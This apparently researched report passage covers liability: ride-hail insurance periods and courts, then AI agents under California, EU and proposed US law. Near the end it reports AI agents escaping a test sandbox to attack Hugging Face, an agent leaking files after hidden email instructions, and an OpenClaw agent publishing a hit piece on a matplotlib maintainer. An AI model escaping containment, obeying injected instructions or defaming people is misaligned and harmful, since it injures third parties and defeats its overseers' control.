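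This separation probably made the compromise possible, because Uber could pay to insure waiting drivers without conceding that it employed them. But under the model bill's definitions, a company does not control its drivers or their cars unless a written contract provides otherwise. Control is central to vicarious liability, so this definition gave the companies a useful argument in court.

### Should a waiting driver carry less insurance?

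Advocates for the Liu family wanted the same limits in all three periods, and consumer groups argued that coverage for an injury should not be lower because of when it happened. A single set of limits was workable, since two cities adopted one. According to NAIC, Birmingham, Alabama, required $1 million in every period in July 2014, while Milwaukee required only $50,000 per person and $100,000 per accident for injuries, and $10,000 for property damage.

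The companies repeated that a waiting driver was a private motorist in an empty car, and added that higher limits would tempt drivers to claim on the company's insurance after a private trip. The consultancy Milliman, working for Uber, estimated that waiting drivers added only $0.70 to the average cost of a personal policy. The insurers' consultants produced much larger estimates, but the figures are compatible because Milliman spread the cost over all policyholders, while the insurers' figures were for people who drove for the apps.

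Fewer people can be hurt when a car has no passengers, which is a good reason for a lower insurance limit per crash but a poor one for a lower limit per person, since a pedestrian's injuries don't depend on who is in the car. The better defence of the $50,000 figure is cost, or the fact that most motorists carry no more than that.

In 2026 Uber applied the same argument to Period 2. It asked NCOIL to amend its model law so that a driver on the way to a passenger would need only 50/100/25 coverage instead of $1 million. NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026), the draft minutes of a June meeting, records Uber's Brad Nail telling legislators that the risk in Period 2 is closer to that in Period 1 because the car is still empty. Under the amendment, the pedestrian in the example would receive $50,000 in Period 2 instead of $300,000.

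Passmore, now at the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, opposed the change. He argued that drivers behave very differently once they are heading for a passenger who could cancel within the first five minutes. Insurers had also designed their add-ons around the existing limits, and he thought changing the limits would cause the disputes the model law was meant to prevent. When Nail suggested that states had already made the changes, Passmore corrected him, saying that North Dakota had renamed the periods but no state had lowered the Period 2 limits. Some legislators have tried to lower them, including in a Florida bill that proposed 50/100/25 for drivers without a passenger from July 2026, according to BillTrack50's summary.

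### The drive back after a drop-off

Even with the periods defined, a driver's protection could differ from one to the next. In April 2017, Bonni Genzer accepted a passenger at Oklahoma City's airport and drove about 139 miles to Woodward. On the way back, an oncoming truck threw up a piece of metal that went through her windscreen and hit her in the face. The truck didn't stop, and nobody ever identified its driver.

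Genzer needed uninsured-motorist cover, which pays people injured by a driver who has no insurance or can't be found. Uber's insurer, James River, had issued two policies. One applied to drivers who were on their way to collect a passenger or were carrying one, and it included uninsured-motorist cover. The other applied to drivers waiting for requests, and it didn't include that cover in Oklahoma because the Uber affiliates that bought the policy had waived it.

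Genzer, the driver in *Genzer v. James River Insurance Company* (2019), first reported that she had been available for rides. James River refused her claim, saying she had been offline. When she sued, she argued instead that her journey home was part of the trip she had accepted, and stressed that she hadn't known the destination until she accepted. James River answered that the trip ended when the passenger got out, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The court also held that Oklahoma had not adopted a doctrine that would have limited James River to its first reason for refusing the claim. By then both sides accepted that it didn't matter whether she had been online, because Genzer had conceded that the policy for waiting drivers was irrelevant and was claiming only under the policy for accepted trips.

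Genzer's return trip was a direct result of the ride, and a taxi driver would regard it as work. But the policies treated it as waiting if she was logged in, and as private driving if she wasn't. The contracts made one exception, applying the policy with uninsured-motorist cover to drivers waiting on the premises of a public airport. If a truck had thrown the metal at Genzer while she waited there for a request, that policy would have covered the car she was driving.

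Other drivers have had the same problem in Period 1. Rough Notes' *Uber and under* describes a suit in which a trial court ruled that state law allowed a ride-hail company to waive underinsured-motorist cover, which tops up the payment when the other driver has too little insurance. The appeals court pointed to a provision that removed the requirement for this cover if any insured named in the policy rejected it. Colorado had a different problem, because its $50,000 minimum for logged-in drivers did not specify the type of cover. The Colorado Bar Association noted that it might include uninsured-motorist cover as well as liability.

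### Drivers with two apps open

Many drivers keep Uber and Lyft open at once and take whichever request comes first. The NAIC warned in 2015 that this would make it hard to decide who had to insure them in Period 1, and in 2023 it still described drivers' use of several apps at once as a concern.

If a driver with both apps open hits someone while waiting for a request, both companies owe primary cover under California's law and the model bill, and neither text puts one ahead of the other. If the driver has accepted an Uber request but left Lyft on, the driver is in Period 2 for Uber, with $1 million of cover, and may still be in Period 1 for Lyft, with $50,000. A victim can be confident that some policy applies, so any dispute is mostly between the insurers.

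Colorado's law divides a claim "on a pro rata basis" among all the policies that apply, but then describes this as an "equal division", which leaves each policy's share unclear. Lyft's $50,000 policy would pay about $14,000 of a $300,000 claim if pro rata means in proportion to the policies' limits, but the full $50,000 if it means equal shares.

### California's cut to uninsured-motorist cover

California's 2014 ride-hail law required $1 million of uninsured and underinsured motorist cover while a passenger was in the car. In October 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 371* (2025) (SB 371) cut this to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, effective January 2026. It left the $1 million liability requirement and the limits for waiting drivers unchanged.

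How much a passenger can recover now depends heavily on who caused the crash. A passenger with a $300,000 injury still has $1 million of cover if the Uber driver caused it, but only $60,000 if an uninsured driver ran a red light and hit the Uber, which leaves a shortfall of $240,000. The second limit, which caps the total for all passengers, matters when several are hurt. Advocate Magazine's *Uber and Lyft's other limitation on injured parties' rights to recover damages* (2026), by two lawyers who represent injured people, gives the example of six passengers with losses of at least $100,000 each. They would have $300,000 to share under the new limit, or $50,000 each if they divide it equally, while the old limit would have covered $600,000 of their losses.

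Uber and Lyft sponsored SB 371, according to the California Senate's *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas Announce Support for Historic Legislation*. The bill was part of a deal with labour and could take effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1340, which concerned drivers' collective bargaining rights and had the support of the service workers' union SEIU California. The Assembly passed SB 371 by 77 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 371* (2025).

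The companies based their argument on fares. Uber told the California Assembly Committee on Insurance that government-required insurance made up 45% of a typical Los Angeles fare in May 2025. That figure covers all required insurance, so it doesn't show how much riders were paying for this part of it. The companies also blamed some lawyers for fraudulent or inflated claims.

There is independent evidence that these claims were expensive. When James River gave up Uber's business in 2019, the insurer's chief financial officer blamed the account's problems partly on Florida's many uninsured and underinsured drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Why James River Insurance Dumped Uber Account* (2019). James River had just set aside another $50 million for its 2016 and 2017 losses on Uber.

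The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that 17% of the state's drivers had no insurance, and that a cut would move the cost of injuries to hospitals, public health programmes and other insurers. The committee's analyst largely agreed. An earlier version of the bill would have set the limits at $50,000 and $100,000, and company data suggested that about 40% of claims would exceed them. Some of the excess would fall on passengers' own car insurance, raising ordinary motorists' premiums, and some passengers would receive no compensation for it. The analyst also cited a joint study by two state agencies, which found that the average uninsured-motorist claim was much larger than the average claim for death or injury under the liability cover.

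One company told the committee that passengers could use their own car insurance, health insurance or workers' compensation, which would pay faster and control costs better. That is reasonable for passengers who have those policies, but people without a car, who are presumably among the most frequent users of ride-hail services, are the least likely to have uninsured-motorist cover.

Both sides made claims about who ends up paying, and California will get some data on this. The legislature stated in the act that it intends drivers and riders to benefit from the savings, but the act does not require the companies to lower fares. It does require the Public Utilities Commission to publish average fares for each half-year from July 2025 to December 2026, in a report due by February 2027. A fuller study of the insurance coverage is due by the end of 2030.

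Other states are divided. New York requires $1.25 million in coverage, and BRG's consultancy report *Analysis of the Economic Effects of NY Statute VTL Article 44-B* (2026) argued that cutting this to $25,000 per person would not expose riders or drivers to unreasonable losses. Colorado, by contrast, began requiring uninsured motorist protection for both drivers and riders in 2022, under the General Assembly's *Rideshares And Uninsured Motorist Insurance Coverage* (2022).

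### Can a victim still sue the company?

When a victim's losses exceed $1 million, lawyers in California still argue that Uber and Lyft are vicariously liable for their drivers. Uber wants the model law to stop such suits. Its head of complex litigation, Scott Jalowiec, told the June 2026 meeting that the company faces almost 1,000 lawsuits a year and that the vast majority don't allege that Uber did anything wrong. He said Uber sometimes spends $100,000 defending a case that settles for $15,000 out of the insurance policy. In a Philadelphia case he described, a speeding drunk driver rear-ended an Uber, and the victim's lawyers sued the company.

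The text proposed in NCOIL's *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2026) would exempt a ride-hail company from liability for harm from the use of a car in connection with its app, unless the company's own gross negligence or crime caused the harm. The app would not count as a product, which would rule out strict product liability. Drivers would be independent contractors if the company did not set their hours, dismiss them for refusing a ride, stop them from working for rivals between rides or restrict their other jobs. In 2013, much the same freedoms made Judge Chen doubt whether drivers would count as employees.

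Jalowiec assured the legislators that Uber would remain fully accountable for its own negligence. Edmond Jordan, a Louisiana representative, pointed out that the amendment referred to gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. If an app distracted drivers in a way that a careful company would have noticed and fixed, as the Lius alleged, the victim might have no claim against the company. Nail replied that Uber had possible new language and offered to discuss it privately.

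The personal insurers accepted all of the amendments except the lower limit for Period 2. Under the original compromise, a pedestrian injured by a driver on the way to a passenger had $1 million of insurance to claim against and could sue the company for anything above that. With both the lower limit and the amendment on the company's liability, the insurance would drop to $50,000 and the suit would usually fail. NCOIL did not adopt the amendments at its July 2026 meeting, where they remained proposals, and it renewed the model law until its annual meeting later in the year.

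## How does the law now divide responsibility between provider, deployer and user?

The ride-hail statutes settled who had to insure a driver and left fault to the courts. Courts have even more to decide about AI agents. California has removed one defence, the European Union has given each party safety duties, and several bills in the US Congress would go further. Where none of these applies, a victim has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, while the companies use contracts to shift losses among themselves. None of the enacted rules depends on whether an agent is waiting, working or has handed its work over.

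### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added a section to the state's Civil Code on defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In the example of the shop's purchasing agent, it would bind the laboratory, the software firm and the shop.

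Normally, a careless defendant can escape liability if an independent event broke the causal chain between the carelessness and the injury. A company could have tried to argue that its agent's own decision was such an event. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, acknowledged that no court had tested this argument and called the bill "largely preemptive". Companies facing claims over AI had instead relied on defences such as free speech and the federal law that protects online platforms. The bill's supporters didn't want to wait for a test case. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

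Without this defence, some defendants may lose cases they would otherwise have won, but AB 316 creates no new ground for suing them. The analysis gives the example of a company that skips recommended safety tests on its navigation software. A self-driving car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and hits a pedestrian. The company can't blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or the testing was flawed.

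TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would amount to strict liability because defendants could no longer argue about foreseeability or a user's mistakes. The final text seems to address most of that objection, since it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Those exceptions also explain why the statute doesn't divide the loss. Because they can no longer blame the machine, the laboratory, the software firm and the shop have more reason to blame each other, and AB 316 gives the court no rule for choosing between them. It may prevent a court from assigning fault to the AI system itself, as the mock jurors described earlier did when they gave it 15%. An AI system is not a legal person, so a California court would presumably have to divide that 15% among the real parties, but the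 statute doesn't specify how.

Foreseeability also leaves the laboratory a weaker form of the old argument. It can't defend itself by claiming that the agent chose to break into the supplier's ordering system, but it can claim that no careful company would have predicted the break-in, and much of the evidence would be the same. That claim is now hard to make about hacking by a newly released, capable model, because in July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. A laboratory might still argue that stranger behaviour was unforeseeable.

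### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada had already tried something close to the autonomy defence. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

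Air Canada argued that the chatbot was separate from the airline. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for the chatbot as part of its website. The airline was therefore liable for its own failure to check what it told customers, a simpler basis than vicarious liability. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

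The ruling helps customers more than strangers. The tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt. The job applicant whose papers the shop's agent leaked has no such relationship with the software firm. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier should bear part of the loss.

The decision gives limited guidance even on carelessness. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary from the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might describe the chatbot's training and testing, and argue that the answer was wrong but not negligent. It might also rely on terms of use that disclaim liability for mistakes, which Air Canada apparently did not do.

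The commentary places the case in a long line of decisions that treat a computer as a tool of the business using it. In 1972 an American appeals court held State Farm to an insurance renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning fits an agent less well, because nobody directs each of its steps. The result would probably be the same, though, because a business that chooses to automate its dealings with customers is still the one dealing with them.

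### Who has which duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the parties before anything goes wrong. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains the Act's "providers" as developers of AI systems and its "deployers" as users. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model and sells it under its own name is therefore a provider, and the business that uses the agent is a deployer. The company that made the model has a separate label, because the Act also regulates general-purpose models. The EU's product liability rules use another set of terms.

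| Party in the example | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory (model provider) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Manufacturer of a component |
| The software firm (deployer) | Provider of an AI system | Manufacturer of the product |
| The shop (user) | Deployer | Usually no role |

The laboratory must document its model and give firms that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Laboratories with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

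Most of the Act's detailed duties for the other two parties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The firm that builds such a system must manage its risks, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and write instructions. The business that uses it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs the business controls. These duties roughly match what each party can do, since the software firm can build a stop button but only the shop can make sure someone is there to press it.

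These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

An agent that only orders stock would probably never be high-risk, so the shop could use it without most of these duties. But if the shop instructed the same agent to rank job applicants, it could make the agent a high-risk system. The Act would then treat the shop as the provider, with the builder's duties as well as the user's, which few shopkeepers would expect.

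The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it gives an injured person no right to claim compensation. A breach of the Act may help the victim show carelessness in a national court. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the Parliament failed to get close to an agreement. Claims based on fault, including most claims against a business that merely uses an agent, therefore depend on the law of each member state.

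### Strict liability for software makers

The EU did agree on product liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made that date one day earlier. The directive counts software as a product even when the software runs on a server, so the purchasing agent would be a product in Dublin but, as described earlier, probably not in London.

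Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. The software firm is liable as the manufacturer of the agent. The laboratory can be liable too. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable for damage when the manufacturer controlled the component's integration into the product. If both are liable, the victim can recover the whole loss from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. The shop has no strict liability unless it substantially modifies the agent.

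The directive also changes when a product has to be safe. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates that the manufacturer still controls. Suppose the shop starts using the agent in January, and in March the software firm switches to a new version of the model that follows hidden instructions in emails. The firm can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe in January. Most commercial agents run on their makers' servers and change often, so many makers will stay responsible for as long as the service runs, including while the agent is on standby.

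The directive is less useful for agents because it covers only some kinds of harm. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. None of the three victims in the shop example would clearly qualify. The job applicant has lost privacy, which does not count by itself. The other shop and the wrongly pursued café are businesses with financial losses. A stranger whose family photographs were wiped by an agent would have a stronger claim. Purchasing agents mostly cause financial harm, so their victims will usually need another basis for a claim, such as data protection law or ordinary negligence.

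Free and open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption does not protect a firm that builds a commercial agent on an open-source model, and that firm may then bear the liability alone. The directive also eases the victim's burden of proof in technically complex cases.

### What a contract can move

Between the companies, contracts do much of the dividing. They deal with two kinds of loss, and it is easy to confuse them.

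A first-party loss falls on someone who signed the contract. If the shop's agent orders 500 crates of milk instead of 50, the shop loses money, and its contract with the software firm usually determines whether it can recover any. Commercial software terms often exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer has paid over some period. A shop that pays $1,200 a year and loses $9,000 on milk might recover at most $1,200 under a cap set at one year's fees, even if the firm was careless. Courts may refuse to enforce a clause that is too one-sided, especially against consumers, but two businesses are generally bound by what they agreed.

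A third-party loss is one suffered by someone outside the contract. Companies can allocate it with an indemnity, a promise by one to reimburse the other for claims that outsiders bring. Suppose a court orders the software firm to pay the applicant $40,000 for the leaked papers, and the shop had agreed to indemnify the firm for claims arising from the shop's use of the agent. The firm pays the applicant and seeks reimbursement from the shop. If the shop has only $5,000, the firm bears the remaining $35,000. The applicant, who is not a party to the contract, receives $40,000 either way.

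An indemnity is therefore worth only what the company that gave it can pay. It can still indirectly affect people outside the contract. A laboratory that expects its customers to reimburse it for every claim has less to gain from making its model safer, and a small customer bankrupted by one large claim cannot compensate later victims.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, accuses the leading developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The complaint has some force when the model itself is at fault, but less when the customer gave an agent a payment card and an open inbox. The institute has drafted a model bill on product liability that would void any contract shifting a frontier developer's liability to another business. This would protect small firms, but it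 would also stop a developer and a bank from agreeing to divide liability differently when both could judge the risk.

The EU's product liability directive is narrower. Contracts can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but the companies remain largely free to agree among themselves who ultimately pays.

### Five proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made at least five proposals relevant to harm by agents. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

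| Proposal | Who would answer | On what standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Carelessness, broken promises, or strict liability for dangerous defects | Introduced in 2025 as S. 2937 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Knowledge for operators, something close to negligence for developers | Reported as introduced on 1 October 2026 |
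| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability even with reasonable care | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| AI AGENT Act | Companies that supply agents to consumers | Duties of care and loyalty towards the user | Introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051 and pending in committee |

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, goes into the most detail on liability. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend product manufacturers, lists four grounds for suing a developer under it: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took "all possible care". The blog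 criticises the bill for building a federal system on findings about chatbot deaths before any court had ruled on liability for them.

The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it harder for a laboratory to deny responsibility for an ability it never meant to create. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the applicant, the other shop and the café could all have a claim, subject to proof. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would cover both the software firm and the laboratory. The shop would be a "deployer", which the bill defines as anyone who uses or operates the system for their own purposes.

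Deployers would be treated as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Using it as the developer intended would not count as either. The court would have to dismiss a deployer that did neither, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable "to the same extent" as the developer would have been. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but might not recover anything if the developer had no money.

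This stand-in rule makes sense for a large company that chose a supplier nobody can sue. But the definition of a deployer is broad enough to include a corner shop, which might be liable for a defect in a model made by a bankrupt laboratory abroad. The bill would reduce this risk a little by requiring foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

The bill is also unclear about how to divide a loss when both parties were at fault. Each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, this clause would limit each party's liability to its own portion, whereas joint liability usually lets the victim collect the full loss from either party. If a developer caused 60% of a $100,000 loss and the deployer 40%, the victim could collect only $60,000 from the developer. The drafters may have intended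 something else. The bill is clearer about contracts. A clause that unreasonably limits a developer's liability would be unenforceable against deployers.

Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. The bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to create criminal and civil liability when agents hack. Hawley said the aim was to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Roll Call described the bill as upcoming on the morning of 1 October, but later that day *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

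The tests seem to differ somewhat from that description. The Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives one for operators and another for developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than knowledge. If the purchasing agent broke into the supplier's ordering system, the company that made it would therefore be easier to hold liable than the shop that only asked for more milk. The bill would probably not cover the leaked papers or the café's false debt, because the agent did not hack anyone in either case.

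In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan has released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the five proposals, this would probably help the other shop most, because the shop would not have to find out what the laboratory did wrong. Much would depend on the definition of a developer. If it covered both the laboratory and the software firm, they would still have to divide the damages between them.

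The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would likewise apply its liability rule to developers whose models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the rule is one part of a much larger scheme of federal oversight, most of which would not start for 18 months.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about access, and would require large online platforms to admit consumers' agents on the same terms as consumers. In exchange, agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), which describes the June draft, lists these duties. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or go against the user's directions. It must act with ordinary care and skill,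 and keep records that the user can see. The company supplying the agent must take reasonable measures to ensure it complies, and no contract could waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce them and could count each affected user as a separate violation.

These would be strong duties, but the agent would owe them to the user and not to the people it deals with. The draft defers that problem by telling the FTC to develop proposals on harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent suppliers when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more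 than expected would have to rely on existing payment and contract law, which the firm thinks fits agents only partly.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration maintains that Congress doesn't need to do any of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. One advantage of relying on liability is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out which precautions matter, whereas regulators have to guess in advance.

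Under existing US law, the creators of AI are often not liable. A laboratory that took reasonable care, and whose model a court would not treat as a defective product, generally owes a stranger nothing. Bessent seems to have described a different law when he told Congress in September 2026 that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". If he meant this literally, the CLAIM Act draft is closer to his statement than existing law is.

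Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This gap is easiest to see in criminal law. The main American hacking statute requires intent, and when the purchasing agent breaks into the supplier's system, neither the shop nor the companies behind the agent intended it. Civil law has a smaller gap. Suppose the laboratory tested its model for hacking, the software firm blocked the routes it knew about, and the shop gave a sensible instruction, but the agent found a new route anyway. If a jury decides that all three took reasonable care, the other shop can't win a negligence claim, and AB 316 would not change that.

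Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took a position between these two at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, and said state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies to account. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. These views are compatible, because a court can apply negligence law to an agent without a new statute, and a legislature can still decide that negligence law leaves too many victims uncompensated.

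Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to apply negligence rather than strict liability when agents cause harm. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, would often place primary responsibility on the laboratories. A court could agree with both, since the standard of liability is a separate question from who bears most of the responsibility. It might find that the laboratory, deployer and user were all careless and give the laboratory the largest share, because only the laboratory could have retrained the model.

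Lior's approach is most persuasive when the same weakness would have caused harm whichever customer used the model. A model that obeys hidden instructions in emails endangers every business that connects it to an inbox, and it would be wasteful for each to discover this separately. The approach is less persuasive when the harm came from a local choice that the laboratory couldn't see, such as the shop's decision to let the agent send files without approval. Many real cases will involve both. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful its makers have to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

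## Who is responsible when an agent is running without a customer's task?

The rules just described don't change when an agent has no task. If an agent harms a stranger while it waits for work, or while a laboratory is testing it, a court will usually have to ask who was careless, without a customer's instruction to start from. In February 2026, an agent that one man had left running published an attack on a software volunteer, and in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

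### How a waiting agent can act

Most software does little while it waits, but the shop's purchasing agent can do more because it has a timer, saved passwords, a memory and an inbox.

The timer wakes the shop's agent 48 times a day, mostly while nobody is watching. Yao contrasts OpenClaw, which runs on scheduled "heartbeats" like these, with coding tools that may ask for approval before editing a file or running a command.

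Saved passwords and access keys let the agent log in without asking anyone. The shopkeeper grants access once, with a particular job in mind, but that access still works later when the agent is doing something else. For this reason, Yao thinks a single permission request at set-up does little to control an agent that keeps acting over a long period.

An AI model does not by itself retain information between sessions, so the agent's software saves notes in files and loads them the next time the agent runs. The notes can record, for example, that a supplier closes on Fridays. But if they contain a mistake or an instruction planted by a stranger, it can affect what the agent does days later.

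Incoming messages contain text the owner may never have seen. The agent has to read an email to find out whether it matters, and the model may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

In the shop example, a combination of these leaked the job applicant's papers. The timer started a session, a stranger's email supplied the instruction, and saved access to the inbox let the agent send the files. The agent did not need its memory to do this, but a note saved there that night could have led it to send the next applicant's papers too.

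### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw. The agent researched him, published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and replied to the rejection with a link to the post. It later backtracked and apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side.

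The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints his statement with Shambaugh's analysis of it. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

He had authorised a lot. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the changes. He told it to set its own reminders to check for mentions of its name, find new projects and respond to issues. He also told it to blog frequently about its work so he could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

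He says he did not ask for the attack or read the post before the agent published it. When the agent told him about the angry reaction, he replied only that it should "act more professional". He then left it running until six days after the post appeared and has not explained why.

Nobody can check much of this. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Two facts suggest the agent acted alone. The code change, the attack and the apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and the only activity records available are from GitHub, where the agent submitted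 its code. If the operator did direct the attack, he is clearly responsible, because he used a tool to defame someone. Responsibility is harder to assign if his account is roughly true.

It's unclear whether the agent was on standby when it wrote the post. Nobody had asked for an article about Shambaugh, which suggests that it was. But the operator had told the agent to deal with responses to its code, and a rejection is a response. By the markers set out earlier, the rejection opened a task because it met a condition the user had set. Yao divides the episode into stages. The operator authorised an open-ended job, the agent departed from it by turning criticism into a personal attack, and the agent then published the attack without a human check. An instruction as broad as this operator's leaves an agent very little time on standby, since almost anything it comes across can count as its job.

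### The user, the deployer or the provider?

The operator was also the user, and the case against him is fairly strong. Yao would base an operator's liability on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. This operator had granted the agent nearly full autonomy and told it to stop consulting him. Under California's AB 316, he could not argue in his defense that the agent acted autonomously, though he could argue that nobody would expect a coding assistant to attack a reviewer.

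The agent's personality file makes that argument harder to make. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. But it also included instructions not to behave obnoxiously or leak private information, and it contained no tricks for getting around a model's safety training. One blogger whom Shambaugh quotes called it "a very tame configuration". A jury might conclude that an ordinary user could have written the same file without expecting trouble. The operator's conduct after he learned about the post would be harder to excuse, because he could presumably have taken it down.

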